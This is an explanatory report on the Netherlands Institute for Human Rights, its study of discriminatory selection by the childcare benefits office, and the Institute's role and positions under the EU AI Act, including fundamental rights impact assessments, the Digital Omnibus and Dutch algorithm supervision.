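# Jacobine Geel and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights on the EU AI Act and Dutch algorithm oversight

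## Jacobine Geel, the Institute and the lessons of the childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, "the Institute") is the Dutch national human rights institution and equality body. Jacobine Geel, a theologian and television presenter, chaired it while the country was dealing with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities treated parents as fraudsters over small mistakes. The scandal is the background to what the Institute now asks for in the supervision of government algorithms. In November 2024 the government named the Institute as one of the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the European Union's AI Act.

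The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and imposes extra requirements on high-risk systems, including those that public bodies use to assess who is entitled to a benefit. For some other systems, such as chatbots, it mainly requires transparency towards users, and it leaves the rest largely unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), also coordinates the supervision of algorithms.

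### Geel and the office she held

Geel is not a lawyer. The chair must normally qualify for appointment as a judge, but Geel received an exemption, as the columnist Paul Verburgt (2022) noted in *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen* ("This Institute must stop playing judge"). She was chair by September 2021. The local broadcaster Haarlem105 gave her that title when it announced a provincial lecture on freedom that she was to give that month. In June 2023 the Minister for Legal Protection told the lower house of parliament, in *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023), that the sitting chair, whom he did not name, was temporarily unable to work because of illness. J. Silvis was to step in as interim chair.

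Rick Lawson, a professor of European human rights law, now chairs the Institute. His appointment took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Leiden University's staff page, *Rick Lawson*, and he was still chair in November 2026, when Nieuws.nl's *College waarschuwt* (2026) quoted him on the monitoring of demonstrators. Positions the Institute took after June 2023 are therefore the Institute's alone, unless Geel signed them.

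Parliament created the Institute with the *Wet College voor de rechten van de mens* (2011), which took effect on 1 October 2012. Between nine and twelve members govern it. In 2022 it had about 76 full-time posts and a budget of just under €10 million, according to an independent evaluation, *Evaluatie College voor de Rechten van de Mens* (van Dijk, Dijkzeul and de Baaij, 2025). The Institute investigates, advises government and parliament whether or not they ask, reports each year on human rights in the country, and judges individual complaints of discrimination. In 2021 it received 739 requests for a judgment and issued 156, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2021* (2022).

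These judgments are not binding. The Institute can declare that an employer or a public body has discriminated, and it publishes the name of the party it finds against, but it cannot award compensation or overturn a decision. It could go to court to enforce its view, but Verburgt wrote that in practice it does not. It also has limited power over government acts, because equality law covers them only in part.

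### The study of the benefits office

Childcare benefit helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax administration's benefits office, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen, paid it out and checked for errors and fraud. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the office's treatment of parents "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned the next month. The committee did not settle whether the harsh approach had affected everyone equally, but other bodies, including the AP, had found signs that it had not. They described discriminatory risk factors in the selection algorithms and officials' requests for nationality data in certain fraud investigations.

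The first parents brought discrimination complaints to the Institute that same December. Discrimination was hard for them to prove because the decisions they had received did not include the reason the office had picked them for a check, and an administrative court looks mainly at the written grounds of a decision rather than at the selection before it. In the spring of 2021 the Institute decided to obtain the office's data and look for a pattern itself. It published the outcome on 15 September 2022 as *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022), a preliminary study of the alleged discriminatory effects of the office's working methods.

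The data covered everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 or in 2018. The study does not cover the years in between, although accounts of it often give its period as "2014 to 2018". For each of the two years, the Institute calculated how much more often recipients of foreign descent faced a given form of control than recipients of Dutch descent. The table shows the ratios from the Institute's summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

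| Form of control | How it worked | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | An algorithm scored applications; high scores qualified for a manual check | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| HOTHOR ("high benefit, high risk") | A rule selected applications for large amounts | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| CAF | A programme investigated childcare organisations and childminding agencies for organised fraud | 16.10 | Ended in 2018 |
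| DT supervision | Officials checked the basis of a benefit before the final award | 1.6 | 1.19 |
| "Intent or gross negligence" | A label that shut parents out of a personal repayment plan | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV | A register of fraud signals (sample only) | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The "eight times" in press coverage of Geel's remarks is the 8.39 in the first row, which describes selection by one algorithm in one year. For all forms of supervision together, the 2014 ratio was 2, presumably because most checks were DT supervision, where the gap was small. The 8.39 measures who came up for a manual check, not who ended up with a fraud finding, although the ratio of nearly seven for the "intent or gross negligence" label points to a large gap at that later stage too. Parents with that label had to repay the whole debt even if they lacked the income for it.

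The highest ratio in the table belongs to CAF, a programme of fraud investigations aimed at childcare providers, not to the algorithmic risk model, which the office had stopped using by 2019. HOTHOR was a simple rule about the size of the benefit. This matters to the case for regulating AI because rules for AI systems would address one of the mechanisms that affected these families, and probably leave the others to equality law and administrative law.

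### How the burden of proof moved

Dutch equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, which in this law includes descent. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group. One of the Institute's examples is an Italian requirement that firefighters be at least 1.65 metres tall, which excluded mostly women. Indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effect, regardless of intention. A party can still defend such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does not disproportionately harm the people concerned.

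A complainant only has to present facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The other side must then show that it did not break the law. The EU Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have ruled that those facts can be statistical. The Institute derived a two-part test from this case law. A presumption arises if one group is affected "considerably" more often, or if the difference is smaller but persistent and fairly constant. The risk model, HOTHOR, CAF and the "intent or gross negligence" label met the first part. DT supervision, with figures of 1.6 and 1.19, met only the second.

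The Institute concluded that there was enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination based on descent, and that this presumption applied to individual complaints. Parents covered by the study therefore did not have to show why the office had selected them. The office had to rebut the presumption or justify its methods at a hearing in each case. The study did not find that the office had discriminated against any particular person, and it left open whether direct discrimination had also occurred.

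### The government's objections

State secretary A. de Vries replied for the cabinet on 28 November 2022, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). She accepted that the office's methods could have made selection more likely for several groups, including people on low incomes, single people and people of another nationality. In May of that year, the cabinet had already acknowledged institutional racism in this part of the office's supervision. She objected that the statistics were not always clear about the possible explanations for the over-representation, and that it was uncertain whether the Institute had taken enough account of the make-up of the population receiving benefits. The office could not reproduce the analysis because it held no data on ethnicity or descent. It had not selected people by surname or place of birth.

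The first of these objections is a good argument against reading the ratios as a measure of prejudice among officials. If families of foreign descent more often received large benefits, for instance, a rule that targets large benefits would select them more often even if nobody had looked at their origin. The objection is much weaker against the legal conclusion, because in the law on indirect discrimination such a neutral explanation does not remove the unequal effect. The explanation becomes relevant at the next step, where the office may argue that the rule was necessary.

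As for reproducibility, the Institute had worked with data from the tax administration, on the office's premises and laptops. Outside experts in statistics and equality law read the study before publication, and the office reviewed the code to confirm that the results had been calculated correctly. The review did not cover the interpretation, which the Institute kept from the office until the day of publication, so it supports the calculations but leaves their interpretation open to challenge. De Vries also pointed out that the figures for the FSV register did not show why anyone was on it. The Institute had said the same and had called those figures only an indication.

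The individual cases then went mostly against the office. By October 2024 the Institute had upheld six complaints, and a member of parliament asked why the state was still defending itself. According to the exchange, *Vragen van het lid Heite (Nieuw Sociaal Contract)* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024), the Institute had found prohibited indirect discrimination on grounds of race in every published case, because the office could not show that milder means would have failed to achieve its aim. The Institute had not found direct discrimination in any of these cases.

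State secretary Achahbar defended the continued litigation on that basis. The office still contested claims of direct discrimination, and had so far won on that point each time. It no longer always contested indirect discrimination, and in the sixth case, which the Institute decided on 23 September 2024, it had admitted indirect discrimination in its written defence. Its position was therefore narrower than the headline "6–0" suggested, though Achahbar acknowledged that it makes no difference to the parents whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. She added that the office has to respond to each complaint separately because it learns of a complaint only when the Institute passes it on, and that complainants have a right to an individual judgment.

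Heite also asked Achahbar about the cabinet's reported view that the Institute had "stretched" the definition of indirect discrimination. She answered that the definition had stayed the same, but that the Institute had widened the group for whom the burden of proof shifts. It had first applied the shift to people with a foreign or second nationality and to recent immigrants. Later it added complaints about years other than 2014 and 2018, people with what it regarded as a foreign surname, and parents of a child of non-Dutch descent. The government's point was more reasonable than the word "stretched" suggested, because a presumption based on two years of data becomes less secure the further the Institute extends it beyond those years and the groups in the data. The office can still try to rebut the presumption, but it now expects to concede indirect discrimination more and more often.

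### A judge without a judge's powers

A week after the study appeared, Verburgt raised a different objection, to the Institute's role as a judge. He did not dispute the findings, which he thought confirmed the injustice in detail. The Institute's procedure resembles a trial, with a hearing and a verdict, but its rulings are not binding, and the losing party is publicly exposed without a right of appeal. A parent who wins no longer has to argue about whether there was discrimination, but the ruling does not award money or return a child whom the authorities took into care. Verburgt also saw an appearance of bias, because all members except the chair took turns as judges while also advising and campaigning on the same subjects. He wanted the Institute to stop judging once it had dealt with the benefits cases.

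Part of this can be answered from the record. De Vries promised that the benefits office would adopt the Institute's judgments, although they are not binding, and by 2024 the office was conceding indirect discrimination because of earlier judgments. Geel had already given a more general answer in her foreword to the annual report of May 2022, where she wrote that 88 percent of the organisations that the Institute had found to discriminate in 2021 took measures afterwards. That is the Institute's own figure, and "measures" can mean anything from an apology to a new policy. By Verburgt's own count, the Institute found discrimination in only 57 of 157 judgments in 2021, which also weakens the suspicion that it sides with complainants.

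The complaint about the double role has held up better. In 2024 the Ministry of Justice and Security had an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager examine an internal report of suspected wrongdoing at the Institute. The commission recommended that different members handle judging and advising. Its *Samenvatting Rapport Commissie van onderzoek melding vermoeden van een misstand* gives better recruitment for each task as the main reason and does not allege bias in any judgment. Still, this change is close to what would answer Verburgt's objection without ending the complaints procedure.

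### What Geel herself has said

Geel's few known statements on discrimination by government concern the benefits scandal and prejudice. In her May 2022 foreword to an Institute report, she wrote that the scandal had made it more than clear that prejudice has deep roots in Dutch society. She argued that government and citizens must become aware of their prejudices and learn to recognise them in behaviour and policy. She welcomed the cabinet's request for a programme to raise that awareness in the agencies that carry out policy; the Institute ran the programme from 2022 to 2024. She also recalled presenting the Institute's human rights award to Mpanzu Bamenga in December 2021 for his fight against ethnic profiling. The foreword does not mention algorithms. The report's main text discusses them at length, but as the Institute's account rather than Geel's own. It describes research on municipal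 algorithms, advice on a data-sharing bill and talks with other supervisors about the coming AI Act.

Geel's remarks on the study in September 2022 went further than the study did. According to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens, citing the newspaper *Trouw*, she saw sufficient indications that the parents had actually suffered discrimination because of their descent. The Institute had established a presumption of discrimination, which the office could still rebut. The six later judgments supported her view for those complainants, but only on indirect discrimination.

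Geel also signed an undated piece of Institute advice on a decree about equal opportunities in recruitment. Writing for the Institute, she doubted that a duty to report discriminatory requests from clients would work, since clients would probably stop putting such requests in writing, and asked the government to measure its effect. The related bill also touched on digital recruitment. No statement by Geel on an individual article of the AI Act is known. The Institute set out its positions on the Act in its own papers, and EU legislators adopted the final text only in 2024, after the interim chair had taken over.

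## High-risk government systems and the fundamental rights impact assessment

The Institute's fullest account of the AI Act, *Grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (December 2025), explains to supervisors and policymakers how the Act protects fundamental rights. Two months later the Institute told the Senate that this protection does not cover much of what government does with algorithms. The positions in both documents are the Institute's, not Geel's.

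### Which government systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is used in a product that needs an independent safety assessment under existing EU law, such as a medical device (Annex I), or because its use is listed in Annex III. Annex III lists uses in eight areas and includes most of the government systems in this debate. The table shows the uses in four of those areas and the rights the Institute considers most at stake.

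| Area | Uses in Annex III | Rights most at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and public services | Assessing whether someone is entitled to a benefit or service | Social security, non-discrimination, human dignity, an effective remedy |
| Policing | Assessing the risk that someone will reoffend or become a victim; lie detection; weighing evidence; profiling | Fair trial, presumption of innocence, non-discrimination, privacy |
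| Migration | Lie detection; assessing the risk a traveller poses; handling asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people | International protection, non-discrimination, private life, free movement, good administration |
| Education | Admission; evaluating results; choosing a level of education; monitoring exams | Education, non-discrimination |

The Institute cites a student who complained to it that exam-monitoring software did not recognise her face because of her dark skin. Annex III clearly covers such software. The Institute also cites the Crime Anticipation System, which the police have used in Amsterdam since 2015. It divides the city into a grid and predicts the risk of crime for each block. The system may well fall outside Annex III, because the annex's entries on predicting crime concern individual people, not places. The Act bans outright any prediction of a person's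 risk of committing a crime that is based solely on profiling or personality traits. In June 2025 the Dutch police's scientific advisory council went further and advised against any more investment in predicting individual criminal behaviour.

In the same overview, the Institute argues that no general checklist can establish whether an AI system complies with fundamental rights, because the relevant rights depend on how the system is used. The right to a fair trial is central when judges use a system, but much less so when a bank uses one to decide on a mortgage. An assessor therefore has to look at the specific system and its impact on particular people or groups.

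This is hard to reconcile with the design of the Act, which borrows from product safety law. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products, and those who follow the official technical standards are presumed to meet the requirements. A standard can prescribe how to measure error rates for different groups, but the Institute is right that it cannot determine whether a given difference is acceptable in a benefits office.

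### The exemption and its limit

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, this happens if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
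- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

Under Article 6, the exemption also does not apply to systems that profile people. Profiling, which the Act defines by reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Without this rule, a benefits agency could argue that a fraud score only helps prepare an official's own assessment. The childcare benefits model worked that way. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

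Profiling makes an AI system high-risk only if the system is already on the Annex III list. Whether fraud detection is on that list could be disputed. The entry on benefits covers assessing entitlement and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits, and an agency might say that selecting someone for a check is none of these. The Institute discusses fraud detection through risk profiling under this entry, which seems the better reading, since the check is meant to establish whether the person is entitled to the money.

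### What Article 27 requires

By the time a public body wants to use a high-risk system, the provider should have analysed its risks, examined the data for bias, written technical documentation and designed the system so that people can oversee it. The body must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and, if a serious risk appears, stop using it and report the risk. Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to these duties. Drawing on the Act's preamble, the Institute explains that deployers know best how they will use a system and whom it will affect.

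Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare, social services or housing. They must assess every high-risk system on the Annex III list except those for critical infrastructure. Banks and insurers have the same duty when they use AI to set credit scores or to price life and health insurance.

The deployer makes the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, and it must update the information when circumstances change. The assessment has to describe:

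1. the work processes in which the deployer will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use it;
3. the categories of people and groups whom the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal responsibilities and complaints procedure.

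The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and encloses a completed template. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must develop that template as a questionnaire. In November 2025 the Commission said it was preparing guidelines with a template.

Article 27 requires a body to notify a supervisor of its assessment, but not to ask permission to use the system. It also does not require the body to abandon a system above a set level of risk or to consult the people concerned. A poor assessment could therefore meet the formal requirements, at least until a supervisor looks into it.

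### The Dutch questionnaire

The Netherlands already had a more thorough instrument, the Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA). Janneke Gerards and three co-authors wrote it for the Ministry of the Interior in 2021. It is a questionnaire that officials, lawyers and data specialists discuss together. They first discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and the algorithm itself, and then how staff will use the output. Finally, they identify the rights the algorithm affects and judge whether the interference is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

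Article 27 does not explicitly require a body to consider whether it could achieve its aim by milder means. This difference matters because the benefits office lost its discrimination cases on that question. But Article 27 has force because bodies must complete the assessment and send the result to a supervisor, neither of which is mandatory for the IAMA.

In 2022 the lower house of parliament adopted a motion, with broad support according to the Institute, for a compulsory human rights test before government starts using an AI system or algorithm. In July 2023 the state secretary for the interior replied in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023) that the government would consider this together with the duties in the coming AI Act. Parliament had meanwhile asked for an IAMA on all new high-risk algorithms, and the state secretary promised to carry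 out that request. In February 2026 the IAMA was still only strongly recommended.

### The Institute's case for one compulsory test

The Institute raised the matter again in *Inbreng voor de deskundigenbijeenkomst Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2026), its paper for a Senate expert meeting held on 3 February about the national digitalisation strategy. The strategy provides for common digital standards across government, and the Institute wanted a fundamental rights test to be one of them. More generally, it argued that government must prevent violations and not merely repair them afterwards.

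The Institute saw two gaps in Article 27. The article does not prescribe a form for the assessment, so public bodies can decide how to comply. It also covers only high-risk AI systems, so public bodies can introduce any other system without an assessment. The Institute therefore advised the government to develop one compulsory standard instrument for all kinds of AI and algorithms.

The complaint about form is only partly justified. Article 27 prescribes the assessment's contents, and deployers will have to submit the EU template. The Institute had mentioned that template in its December overview but left it out of the Senate paper. In the overview, it made the point more carefully, saying that the protection depends on how detailed and usable such templates turn out to be. That concern remains, since a template could allow superficial answers.

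The Institute rejects checklists but asks for a standard test. These positions are compatible if the test standardises the questions and lets the answers vary by case, as the IAMA does.

The complaint about scope is much stronger, and an example makes it easier to see why.

### An illustration: two ways to select people for a fraud check

Suppose a municipality wants to select welfare recipients for a fraud check. It could train a model on the files of past investigations to give every recipient a risk score. Or an official could write a profile by hand that selects everyone who lives alone, has moved house in the past year and reports irregular income. Both methods select people by general characteristics, and both could affect one ethnic group more than others without using data on ethnicity.

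The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. *Handreiking inventarisatie, identificatie en classificatie AI-systemen* (van Ham, van Deijck and colleagues, 2025), a guide for central government, applies this definition using the Commission's guidelines on it. The definition does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A trained model is therefore an AI system, but a handwritten profile is not, even if a computer applies it to thousands of files.

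| Question or duty | Trained model | Handwritten profile |
|---|---|---|
| AI system under the Act? | Yes | No |
| High-risk? | Yes, if selection for checks falls under the benefits entry; profiling then excludes the exemption | No |
| Provider's duties (risk management, data checks, documentation, design for human oversight) | Yes, for the municipality itself if it builds the model for its own use | No |
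| Deployer's duty to monitor and report | Yes | No |
| FRIA and notification | Yes | No |
| IAMA | Recommended | Recommended |
| Equality and data protection law | Applies | Applies |

The handwritten profile also counts as profiling under the GDPR once a computer applies it. That makes no difference under the AI Act, because the profile is not an AI system. The municipality still has obligations. Recipients can complain of indirect discrimination, and the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The Institute also has a framework for risk profiling that covers such cases.

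The boundary can be hard to draw. If an analyst trains a model, picks the three characteristics that best predict fraud, and puts them into a simple profile, it is doubtful whether people alone have written the rule. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and a municipality that wants to avoid the extra work has a reason to choose the narrower reading.

The same division would have applied in the childcare benefits scandal. The risk classification model would probably have needed an assessment under Article 27, but HOTHOR, the simple rule about large benefits, would not. The state secretary's 2023 letter supports the Institute's position, acknowledging that government use of simpler systems outside the AI Act could also lead to discrimination, as past experience had shown.

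### The cost of a wider test

The difficulty with the Institute's proposal is that it covers all algorithms, including those the government uses to route post, calculate taxes and send reminders. An IAMA takes several specialists' time, and if they had to complete one for every such system, they would probably soon treat it as a routine task. That could also lower the quality of the assessments that matter. The Senate paper does not include a threshold or a cost estimate.

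A short initial screening would remove most of this problem. The government body could ask whether the algorithm influences whom the body checks, pays or refuses, and carry out the full test only if it does. The full test should also take less work for a handwritten profile than for a trained model, because anyone can read the three criteria in the example. Most of the work would be finding out whom the criteria select and whether the municipality needs them.

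EU law probably leaves room for a national requirement of this kind. In the 2023 letter, the state secretary expected little room for new national rules for providers, but did expect room for rules for organisations that use AI systems and for systems outside the Act. The letter was about extra duties to register algorithms and predates the final text of the Act, but a compulsory test for public bodies would also be a rule for organisations that use AI systems.

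### The omnibus and the new dates

The Senate paper gives August 2026 as the start date for the Article 27 duty, which was correct at the time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the duty for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported that day.

The Institute had objected to the direction of these plans in February. It understood the wish to simplify digital rules, but pointed out that many of them exist to protect citizens. It was worried about a growing European tendency to weaken them for the sake of innovation, citing the omnibus proposals as an example. The paper does not criticise individual amendments.

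The European Commission had defended its proposal as a way to strengthen competitiveness and reduce the burden on people, businesses and administrations. Parliament and the Council were more specific about the reason for the delay, saying that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready, which made compliance more expensive than expected. The Netherlands, for example, had not formally settled its supervisory structure when the Institute published its overview. This lack of readiness is a good argument for giving providers more time, but a less convincing one for delaying the FRIA, because a public body does not need a technical standard to work out whom a system will affect, and Dutch bodies have had the IAMA since 2021.

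The final text keeps the FRIA. Some industry representatives had wanted to abolish it, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) in *AI Omnibus*, and there had also been a risk that data protection assessments would in effect replace it. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of their data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. ECNL welcomed this, but EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, warned in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that it could become a shortcut that reduces the FRIA to data protection risks. Deployers must still assess the other rights, but much will depend on the template.

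Other changes affect the Institute's concerns in different ways:

- **Registration.** The Commission had proposed to end the registration of systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption. The final text keeps it, with less information to submit.
- **Staff knowledge.** Organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, only to take measures that support it. In its Senate paper the Institute had relied on the stronger duty when it asked for training in fundamental rights for civil servants.
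- **Bias testing.** Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in an AI system. The benefits office had no such data when the Institute studied its methods. The new rule does not oblige anyone to test, and it does not extend to handwritten profiles.

A high-risk system that enters service before 2 December 2027 falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, but public authorities must in any case bring their systems into line by 2 August 2030. The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, but because of the postponement it now also covers systems that public bodies introduce in the sixteen months after August 2026. A municipality that starts using a fraud model in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before it has to complete a FRIA.

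## The Institute as fundamental rights authority alongside the data protection authority

A public body that completes a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) sends the result to a market surveillance authority, the national supervisor that checks AI systems against the AI Act. The Institute is a fundamental rights authority, not a market surveillance authority. Article 77 of the Act gives fundamental rights authorities, which are existing public bodies, extra powers to investigate high-risk systems, but the Institute cannot ban a system or impose a fine. The positions it has taken on this role are the Institute's rather than Geel's, as Nico Schrijver was interim president by the time it announced the role.

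### How the designation came about

Member states had to publish a list of their fundamental rights authorities by 2 November 2024. In the Netherlands, a working group of supervisors proposed naming the Institute as the authority for fundamental rights in general and the AP as the authority for data protection law. The Institute endorsed this division in its *Position Paper Grondrechtentoezicht AI* (2024), written on 27 September for a round table in the lower house. It was willing to take on the work if certain conditions were met.

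The cabinet sent its list to the European Commission on 19 November, seventeen days late. The *Lijst met vastgestelde autoriteiten ter bescherming van de grondrechten* (2024) divides the work as follows:

- The Institute covers fundamental rights in the broad sense, as laid down in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
- The AP covers data protection law.
- Four judicial authorities, including the procurator general at the Supreme Court, cover data protection when courts carry out their judicial work. This keeps outside agencies from supervising judges.

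The Ministry of Economic Affairs (2024) explained to the lower house that Article 77 supports bodies that already oversee EU rules on fundamental rights. The designation therefore did not create a new mandate. The Institute qualified because it is the national human rights institution and an equality body. The list of designated bodies is provisional, but the cabinet had not changed it by April 2026.

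### What the Institute can do

The table shows the Institute's role at each stage. The first row follows the original text of Article 77, which the omnibus has since affected.

| Article | Situation | Market surveillance authority | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77(1) | The Institute needs information about a high-risk system | Receives notice of the request | Requests the documentation |
| 77(3) | The documentation does not show whether there has been a breach of fundamental rights | Organises a technical test | Asks for the test, giving reasons |
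| 73(7) | Someone reports a serious incident involving fundamental rights | Informs the Institute | Can start its own inquiry |
| 79(2) | A system appears to pose a risk to fundamental rights | Informs the Institute and evaluates the system | Cooperates in the evaluation |
| 82(1) | A system meets all requirements but still poses a risk | Consults the Institute and can then impose measures | Gives its opinion |

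Suppose a municipality trains a model to select welfare recipients for fraud checks, and recipients of foreign descent complain that they keep being selected. The Institute could request the technical documentation and the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). If these give only an overall error rate, the Institute could ask for a test that compares groups. If the test reveals a large difference, the market surveillance authority would evaluate the model with the Institute, and could order the municipality to correct it or stop using it.

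Article 82 may prove the most useful of these provisions against indirect discrimination. A model can meet every technical requirement and still disadvantage one group without sufficient justification. The market surveillance authority can intervene in such a case, but the Institute only advises.

The Institute's power under Article 77 is also limited to documentation that organisations create or keep under the AI Act. The Institute would probably need other powers to repeat its study of the benefits office, because that study relied on data about individual recipients.

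### The dependence on market surveillance authorities

Under the original rules, the Institute could request documents on its own initiative and without help. Everything else in the table requires a market surveillance authority to act. In its December 2025 overview, the Institute called these authorities a crucial link. They have to recognise a risk to fundamental rights and then involve the right body at the right time. The Institute expected many cases to raise fundamental rights questions, some for several rights authorities at once.

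This is a weakness because fundamental rights are new to product safety supervision, where inspectors traditionally look for technical defects. If an authority treats a skewed fraud model as a data quality problem, the Institute may never hear about it. It would then have to rely on discrimination complaints, and its judgments on those are not binding.

The powers will also become useful later than planned. In November 2024 the cabinet expected the rights authorities to start using them on 2 August 2026. Because the omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems, organisations do not yet have to produce most of the documents that the Institute could request.

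### Whether the omnibus changed Article 77

Under the original Article 77 of the *EU AI Act*, a rights authority could "request and access any documentation created or maintained under this Regulation" if it needed the documentation for its work. It only had to inform the market surveillance authority. The Commission's omnibus proposal would have ended this direct access.

In a letter to the Senate dated 13 March 2026, *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), the Institute's chair, Rick Lawson, objected that rights authorities would be able to obtain information only through market surveillance authorities, and so could no longer investigate high-risk systems independently. He expected this to create extra work for the market surveillance authorities and unnecessarily strain their relationship with the rights authorities. The European networks of equality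 bodies and human rights institutions had raised similar concerns, and the EU's data protection authorities feared that supervision would become less efficient. The Dutch government had not made the issue part of its negotiating position.

Lawson did not reject the whole package and was hopeful, for example, that the registration duty for exempted systems would survive. He also criticised the lack of impact assessments for the omnibus proposals, which made it hard to judge their effect on fundamental rights or how much they would reduce the regulatory burden.

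The final omnibus affected Article 77. EDRi listed the article among the safeguards that the omnibus weakens or complicates in its June 2026 analysis of the agreed text. The Institute will therefore probably have to go through a market surveillance authority for at least some of its requests.

Such a change could spare organisations from answering the same questions several times, and it fits the call in the omnibus preamble for supervision without overlaps or conflicting interpretations. In the Netherlands the gain would be small, since there are only two rights authorities outside the courts. The loss could be larger, because direct access lets the Institute look into a system that the market surveillance authority has overlooked or does not consider a priority.

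### The AP as algorithm supervisor

For most government systems, the Institute will depend on the AP as the market surveillance authority. The AP already had a coordinating role, which came out of the coalition agreement of December 2021. In that agreement, the parties promised a supervisor to check algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. A year later, the Ministry of the Interior (2022) described a more modest task. From January 2023, the AP would identify risks that cut across sectors, improve cooperation between supervisors and work with them on a common explanation of the rules. It would receive €1 million for this in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026.

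The coordinating role gave the AP no new enforcement powers. The other supervisors kept their own tasks, and the AP could already impose fines under the GDPR if an algorithm processed personal data unlawfully. The ministry had considered a central complaints desk, but the experts it consulted saw little use for one and feared that people would find it even harder to know where to go. They also warned that the AP could not solve every problem with the money available.

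The AP and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure (RDI) then gave the government their final advice on the AI Act, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), after a year of consultation with other supervisors. For Annex III systems and prohibited practices, they recommended a small number of market surveillance authorities that would work closely with the inspectorates for education, labour, healthcare and other fields. They thought that making every inspectorate a market surveillance authority would not work, because the Act requires supervision of the whole chain from provider to deployer, which does not fit the existing role of many inspectorates. They recommended that the inspectorates have a say in the priorities, and said supervisors could take on new tasks only if they received enough money and staff.

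In a footnote, the AP and the RDI pointed out that the AP can already act when the processing of personal data violates other Charter rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The division between the Institute and the AP is therefore less strict than it appears in the official list, and a discriminatory fraud model, for example, concerns them both. The Institute also addresses the AP's subjects. In its Senate paper of February 2026, it worried that the national digitalisation strategy treated legal and ethical considerations as obstacles to data sharing. This overlap does little harm when the two bodies give advice, but in an investigation they would have to agree on who does what.

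The Institute has not publicly criticised the AP's supervision. It supported the division of tasks from the start, and its December overview neutrally describes the AP's algorithm directorate as one of the results of the childcare benefits scandal. It did call the combination of market surveillance and fundamental rights expertise "innovative but complex", and wrote that its success depends on clear responsibilities, efficient exchange of information and enough capacity at all the authorities involved.

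### The implementing bill

The AI Act applies directly in the Netherlands, but the market surveillance authorities need a Dutch law to give them their formal task and powers. The government should have designated them by 2 August 2025 but published its plan only on 20 April 2026, with a draft bill for a six-week public consultation. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate (2026), the cabinet chose to design the supervision carefully and accepted that the law would probably be late.

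The cabinet wants ten market surveillance authorities. The AP would supervise most Annex III uses, including those in public benefits, education, employment, policing and migration. It would also supervise most of the bans and transparency duties. The financial supervisors AFM and DNB would be responsible for financial institutions, and existing product inspectorates for AI in products such as toys and medical devices. The AP and the RDI would coordinate the supervision.

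This would give the AP a great deal of responsibility. As an internal safeguard, the bill, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, would put one board member other than the chair in charge of the AI Act, and the AP could not take a decision under the Act without that member's vote. The AP would also have to separate its AI staff from staff working on its other tasks.

Market surveillance authorities would have strong powers, such as fining a deployer that fails to carry out a required FRIA and having inspectors use a false identity to gain access to an AI system. The Institute would have none of these powers. Where necessary for their work, the rights authorities would have to make and publish agreements with each other and with the market surveillance authorities. The rights authorities could also exchange information among themselves, including personal data.

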